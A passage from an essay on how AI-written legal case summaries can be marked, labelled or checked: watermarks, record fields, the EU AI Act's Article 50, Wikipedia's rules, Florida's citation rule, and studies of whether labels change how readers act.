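A statistical watermark is a pattern in the words themselves, so it survives copying and pasting. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) described a simple version in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. Before the model picks each token, software uses a secret key and the previous token to put part of the vocabulary on a "green" list. The model then favours green tokens slightly. A reader notices nothing, but a detector with the key can count the green tokens and calculate

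*z* = (*G* − *γT*) / √(*Tγ*(1 − *γ*)).

*T* is the number of tokens, *G* is the number of green tokens, and *γ* is the share of the vocabulary on each green list. Text written without the watermark should score close to zero.

Suppose half the vocabulary is green at each token, and the watermark raises the share of green tokens in the text to two-thirds. A 300-token case summary would then have 200 green tokens instead of the 150 expected by chance, for a score of about 5.8. Fewer than one in a million unwatermarked texts would score that high. A 30-token sentence copied from the summary would have 20 green tokens instead of 15 and score only 1.8. About one human-written sentence in twenty would score at least as high, so the score would be weak evidence of a watermark.

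Google's SynthID uses a more elaborate method, which Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) describe in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*. The model proposes several candidates for the next token, and one is selected through knockout rounds scored with a secret key. In a live test on nearly 20 million Gemini responses, users rated watermarked and unwatermarked answers about equally.

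A text watermark can only be embedded where the writer could have chosen among several words. Legal summaries offer fewer of these choices than most prose, because case names and phrases from statutes must be reproduced exactly. Google also warns in its documentation that thorough rewriting or translation can greatly reduce the detector's confidence.

### Fields in the database record

A publisher already knows which of its summaries a model wrote, so it can record that in fields beside the text:

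| Field | Possible entry | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Model name, version and date, or "staff editor" | Find every summary from a faulty model version |
| Source | The court's opinion, as corrected on a given date | Find summaries made from outdated text or from other summaries |
| Human review | "None", or who compared the summary with the opinion, and when | Leave unreviewed summaries out of a search or training set |

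In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium published PROV, a general standard for recording where information comes from. A PROV record can show that one document derives from another and name the person or program responsible. UniProt's evidence codes serve a similar purpose for individual statements about proteins.

The review field needs to state which texts the reviewer compared. "Approved" could mean that an editor read the whole opinion or only corrected the spelling.

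Fields are easy to fill in when a program creates the summary but hard to reconstruct later. Like CanLII's label, they disappear if someone copies only the text.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has made some of this marking compulsory. Article 50(2) requires providers, the companies that put generative AI systems on the market, to give the output a machine-readable mark and make it detectable as AI-generated. Article 50(4) requires deployers, the organisations that use such systems professionally, to disclose visibly that a text is AI-generated if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small firms.

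Ropes & Gray's *You talkin' to me?* (2026) explains that an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus gave systems on the market before August 2 until December 2, 2026 to meet the marking duty. That deadline has passed. The amendment did not extend the deadline for labeling published text.

A voluntary code of practice, published on June 10, 2026, sets out how companies can comply. The European Commission (2026) reports that about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Under the code, most AI output needs at least two kinds of mark, typically signed metadata and a watermark. IPTC (2026), which sets technical standards for news publishers, considers C2PA the only technology that meets the code's description of signed metadata.

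The code is less demanding for plain text. Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) reports that the code treats free-form text as unable to carry metadata and exempts text of under 200 tokens from watermarking. PLMJ's *Code of Conduct on the transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) reports that longer passages need only one kind of mark, and that only specialists will have access to the less reliable detection tools, including those for text watermarks. A law clerk who suspected that a paragraph was AI-generated might therefore have no way to test it.

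The code also encourages providers to record the system, its provider, the time, the model version and the type of operation. PLMJ's list has no field for the source document or human review, the two fields that would help most with a case summary. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, adds that no single marking technique meets all four of the law's requirements: effectiveness, interoperability, robustness and reliability.

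### Whether a database summary needs a mark or a label

The European Commission's (2026) guidelines on Article 50 list AI summaries among the changes to a text that require a mark. They exempt grammar correction, minor polishing and translation. According to Covington, the May draft had required marks on translations too. A machine translation of an editor's headnote therefore needs no mark, even though choosing *licenciement* instead of *congédiement* could cause a French search to miss the case.

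Other derivative content probably falls outside the duty. The guidelines exclude single words and short data labels, which seems to cover keywords, areas of law and a citator's coloured flag. They also exclude output that only machines process, which might cover the summaries that Reuter and colleagues attached to passages before indexing, as long as no user ever saw them. The guidelines don't exclude a summary of two or three sentences in a list of search results, but it would usually be under 200 tokens, so the code wouldn't require a watermark. Readers may see only that summary before deciding whether to open the case.

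A case summary needs a visible label if it informs the public on a matter of public interest, which it probably does. The guidelines count text as published even if readers have to pay for it, and they list "the administration of justice" among the relevant topics. Their closest example, an AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision, needs a label. A publisher could still argue that a routine contract dispute doesn't merit public debate. The rule doesn't cover an answer that a chatbot gives only to the person who asked, so a stored summary could need a label when the same words from an AI research assistant would not.

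A publisher can avoid the visible label if a person reviews the text or exercises editorial control over it, and someone takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. The European Commission requires the reviewer to know the subject and check the facts. A spelling check, an automated review or a quick sign-off isn't enough. The exception no longer applies if AI makes substantive changes after the reviewer approves the text.

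This exception gives publishers a reason to pay for real review, but it also makes a missing label ambiguous. An unlabelled summary might be an editor's own work or a model's draft that an editor checked. It might also be older than the rule, since text generated and published before August 2, 2026 needs no label.

CanLII already labels its summaries without any EU rule requiring it. According to Garina, the draft guidelines applied the Act to organisations outside the EU if people in the EU use the AI system's output. It is unclear how many EU readers a Canadian database would need before the Act applied to it.

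### Wikipedia's rules against machine-written articles

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, so no publisher knows where its text came from. Its volunteers have responded by restricting AI text instead of labelling it. Since March 2026, the English-language edition has prohibited editors from using language models to generate or rewrite article content. Editors may still use them for translation and for basic copyediting of their own writing, provided a human checks the output.

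Deleting an English Wikipedia article normally involves about a week of discussion. In August 2025, the site adopted a speedy deletion rule, G15, that lets administrators skip the discussion for machine-written pages that nobody has properly reviewed. They need to find a sign that any reasonable reviewer would have removed, such as a sentence addressed to the chatbot's user or a reference that plainly doesn't exist. The rule could catch an invented case like *Varghese*, but it would not catch a fluent article that misstates a real case.

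Editors would catch more AI-generated pages if they relied on detection software, but they would also delete more human work. In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024), Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff set two detectors so that each flagged only 1% of articles written before GPT-3.5's release. The detectors flagged more than 5% of English articles created in August 2024. If they still wrongly flagged about 1% of human-written articles, up to a fifth of the flagged articles were false alarms. The detectors may also have missed some AI-generated articles, so 5% is a rough estimate for that month and a poor guide to the share today.

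Detectors raise more false alarms for some writers than for others. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays by people taking an English-language exam. On average, the detectors wrongly classified about 61% of the essays as machine-written. Newer detectors may do better, but Wikipedia's guideline sensibly tells editors that writing style alone doesn't justify sanctions.

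A legal publisher can exclude its own AI summaries without a detector, but CanLII's French-speaking users would then lose the text that lets them find English decisions. A publisher can't exclude court opinions in the same way. If a judge used a chatbot to draft an opinion, it would still bind the parties, and a case-law database that left it out would be incomplete.

### Florida's rule for court filings

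Several of Florida's judicial circuits had ordered people to disclose whether they used AI in a court filing and to certify that the filing was accurate. The Florida Supreme Court replaced those orders on May 28, 2026. Its opinion, *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026), amended a statewide rule so that anyone who signs a filing represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". Judges can penalize a breach with anything from a reprimand to dismissal of the case. An accompanying order bars local courts from requiring AI disclosures or certifications of their own.

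The rule took effect on June 15 and also applies to people without lawyers. The signer vouches for the grounds of the filing only "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief", but the new clause on citations has no such qualification. A signer who honestly trusted a research tool could therefore still be in breach, although the judge would have discretion over the penalty.

The court didn't define "accurately cited", which could mean only that the case name, volume and page are right, or also that the case supports the sentence citing it. Checking only the name, volume and page would catch invented cases and wrong page numbers but miss most misstated holdings. The opinion refers to "fabricated or 'hallucinated' authorities", which fits the narrower meaning, but it also mentions content that is plausible and inaccurate.

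A federal case from North Carolina shows why the wording matters. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a government lawyer, Rudy Renfer, used AI to draft a brief that cited real appeals decisions for statements they didn't contain. He attributed the phrases "mere allegations" and "must have considered" to a decision that included neither. He also cited page 296 of a decision that ends on page 295, an error that simple software could catch.

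Because Renfer's underlying legal arguments were valid, the court thought Rule 11, the federal rule requiring arguments to have a legal basis, was a poor fit. It instead publicly reprimanded him under its inherent authority. Florida's clause would have covered at least the false quotations, whether or not the arguments were sound. Before the hearing in *Fivehouse*, the local US Attorney had told his staff to check every quotation or proposition "with your eyes" in an actual source. That standard also covers misstated holdings, but it applied only to his office.

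### Links that open the wrong case

A judge can check a filing faster if every citation is a link. Bo Xiang and Oliver Roberts have called for hyperlinking as a form of verification. Mary Matuszak, who runs library services for a New York district attorney, argues in a post reproduced in Practice Source's *AI & primary materials* that the idea needs more work. She cites an opinion in which a judge criticised someone's citation errors and made several of his own.

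The judge cited *Hidrofiltros de Mexico v. Rexair* as 335 F.3d 927, but the case is in volume 355. Lexis linked the citation anyway and opened *United States v. Riley*, which occupies pages 919 to 932 of volume 335. Another link, for a Kentucky case called *Dohrman v. Sullivan*, opened a Missouri case. Lexis left one real case unlinked because the judge had used a Westlaw citation number, which was also wrong.

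These look like ordinary typing errors, and the software could easily catch them by comparing the case name in the citation with the name on the page the link opens. UNC Law Library reported that both services have occasionally linked invented cases to real ones, and the same check would catch many of those. Links to a free collection such as CourtListener would also work for people without a Westlaw or Lexis subscription.

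In *Fivehouse*, though, links to the cited decisions would have opened the right cases, and someone would still have had to read them. Links make that reading quicker and probably make skipping it harder to excuse.

### One error, followed from summary to database

Suppose an AI summary of *Doo v. Packwood* presents the trial court's view as the holding, as Westlaw's assistant did in the Stanford test. A lawyer reads the summary and writes in her brief, in her own words, that a court refused to enforce a ban on running a grocery store. She cites *Doo* correctly. The judge adopts her sentence in an opinion, and a database adds the opinion. The table shows which of these steps each scheme would catch.

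| Scheme | Attached to | Applied by | What removes or defeats it | Last useful point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2PA manifest | A file or a fixed passage | The signer's software | Retyping or editing | The stored summary |
| Watermark | Word choices in a passage | The AI provider | Paraphrase, translation or a short extract | The stored summary |
| Record fields | The database entry | The publisher | Copying only the text | The stored summary |
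| Article 50 label | Published text | The publisher | Copying only the text; not required after human review | The stored summary |
| Exclusion | Admission to the collection | Editors or the publisher | A human-written source that repeats the error | Before the summary is stored |
| Florida's rule | The filing | The person who signs | A narrow reading of "accurately cited" | The brief |
| Hyperlink | Each citation | The filer or software | A wrong citation or a paywall | The opinion, if someone reads *Doo* |

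All four marks are lost when the lawyer paraphrases the summary. A better watermark wouldn't fix this, because she wrote the sentence herself. The marks could still prevent the error before she paraphrases. If the summary were labeled as never compared with the opinion, she might open *Doo* and see that the appeals court reversed the trial court.

Exclusion would remove this source, but the lawyer might then ask a chatbot about *Doo* instead. Florida's rule gives her a reason to check, but she may believe she has complied after confirming only that *Doo* exists and that the page number is right. Her opponent has the best reason to read the case, but there may not be an opponent with the time and skill to do it.

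Florida's rule does not require anyone to sign a representation when a judge issues an opinion. A chambers rule like Judge Wingate's, which requires staff to print every cited case, could still catch the error if someone read the printout of *Doo* and noticed which party won.

Once the opinion is in the database, its record is accurate in every field. It lists the court as the maker and the court's own file as the source, and the citation to *Doo* links to the right case. The opinion would pass a publisher's existence check, and Westlaw and Lexis would have no reason to add a notice about false citations. If a model then summarised the opinion faithfully, and an editor compared the two and marked the summary as reviewed, this second summary would be correctly labelled but would still misstate *Doo*.

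If a citator recorded how the new opinion treated *Doo*, a careful editor might still notice that the opinion relies on the case for the opposite of its holding. But citator editors mostly look for criticism and overrulings, and this judge would have cited *Doo* with approval.

Logging, in which a provider records each output, could help after an error has occurred. The EU code treats it as an optional extra, and PLMJ describes it as better suited to text than to images. If the lawyer's research tool had recorded the summaries she opened, a court could have traced the error to its source and the publisher could have corrected it. As far as its opinion shows, the court in *Farris* had no such record. Lawyers could reasonably object to logging, though, because their research history can reveal their strategy.

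### The case against labels

People stop noticing warnings that appear everywhere. The guidelines on Article 50 raise this problem for chatbots and call it "banner blindness". The evidence is better in medicine, where van der Sijs and colleagues found in a 2006 review that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of computerised drug safety alerts. Many of those alerts were irrelevant, so overriding them was often right, but clinicians who get into the habit can also override an alert that matters. A publisher can reduce the problem by keeping the full record in machine-readable fields and showing readers a warning only when it should change what they do.

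A label can also raise trust in whatever lacks one. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues put warnings on some false news headlines. Readers then rated false headlines without a warning as more accurate than they did when no headlines had warnings. A database that labels only its AI text might similarly raise trust in an old headnote that nobody has checked since an editor wrote it. Publishers can address this by labeling every summary, including those written by people, and using "unknown" when they don't know who or what wrote one.

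Human review takes much more time than labeling, because a program can fill in a model's name and version almost instantly. If comparing a summary with its decision took ten minutes, checking CanLII's 950,000 summaries would take about 158,000 hours, or nearly 90 years for one person working full time. A publisher could review the leading cases first and mark the rest as unreviewed.

A simple "AI" or "human" label is misleading when both contributed to a text. An editor may rewrite most of a model's draft, or a model may polish an editor's. Under the guidelines, mixed text counts as AI-generated unless AI did only standard editing, so a reader can't tell from the label how much each contributed. If most lawyers use AI in drafting, a judge would learn very little from a notice on every brief. Florida's approach avoids this problem because it depends on whether the citations are right, regardless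 of who wrote them. That works for a filing, whose signer can check it, but not for a database of a million summaries that nobody signs.

Experiments give mixed evidence on whether readers use AI labels well. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with nearly 5,000 people in the US and UK. An AI label lowered participants' trust in a headline, whether it was true or false and whether a person or a model had written it. A label with this effect doesn't help readers tell accurate text from inaccurate text. The drop in trust was about a third as large as that caused by a "false" label.

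In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues had about 1,600 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policy. The arguments were labeled as written by AI, labeled as written by a human expert, or left unlabeled. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the arguments changed people's views by about the same amount in all three groups.

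*Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders et al., 2025) tested whether members of the public were more willing to act on legal advice from a language model or from a lawyer. People who didn't know the source were more willing to act on the language model's advice. Those who were told the source showed no clear preference for either.

These participants were judging headlines, arguments and advice, usually with no original to consult. A lawyer reading a case summary can open the decision, and the label is useful if it makes her do so. There doesn't seem to be a published experiment testing whether it does. CanLII could run one by labelling summaries "AI-generated" for some readers and "AI-generated; nobody has compared this with the decision" for others, then counting how many open the decision. With about 1,500 readers in each group, the experiment would have a good chance of detecting a rise from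 60% to 65% in the share who open it.
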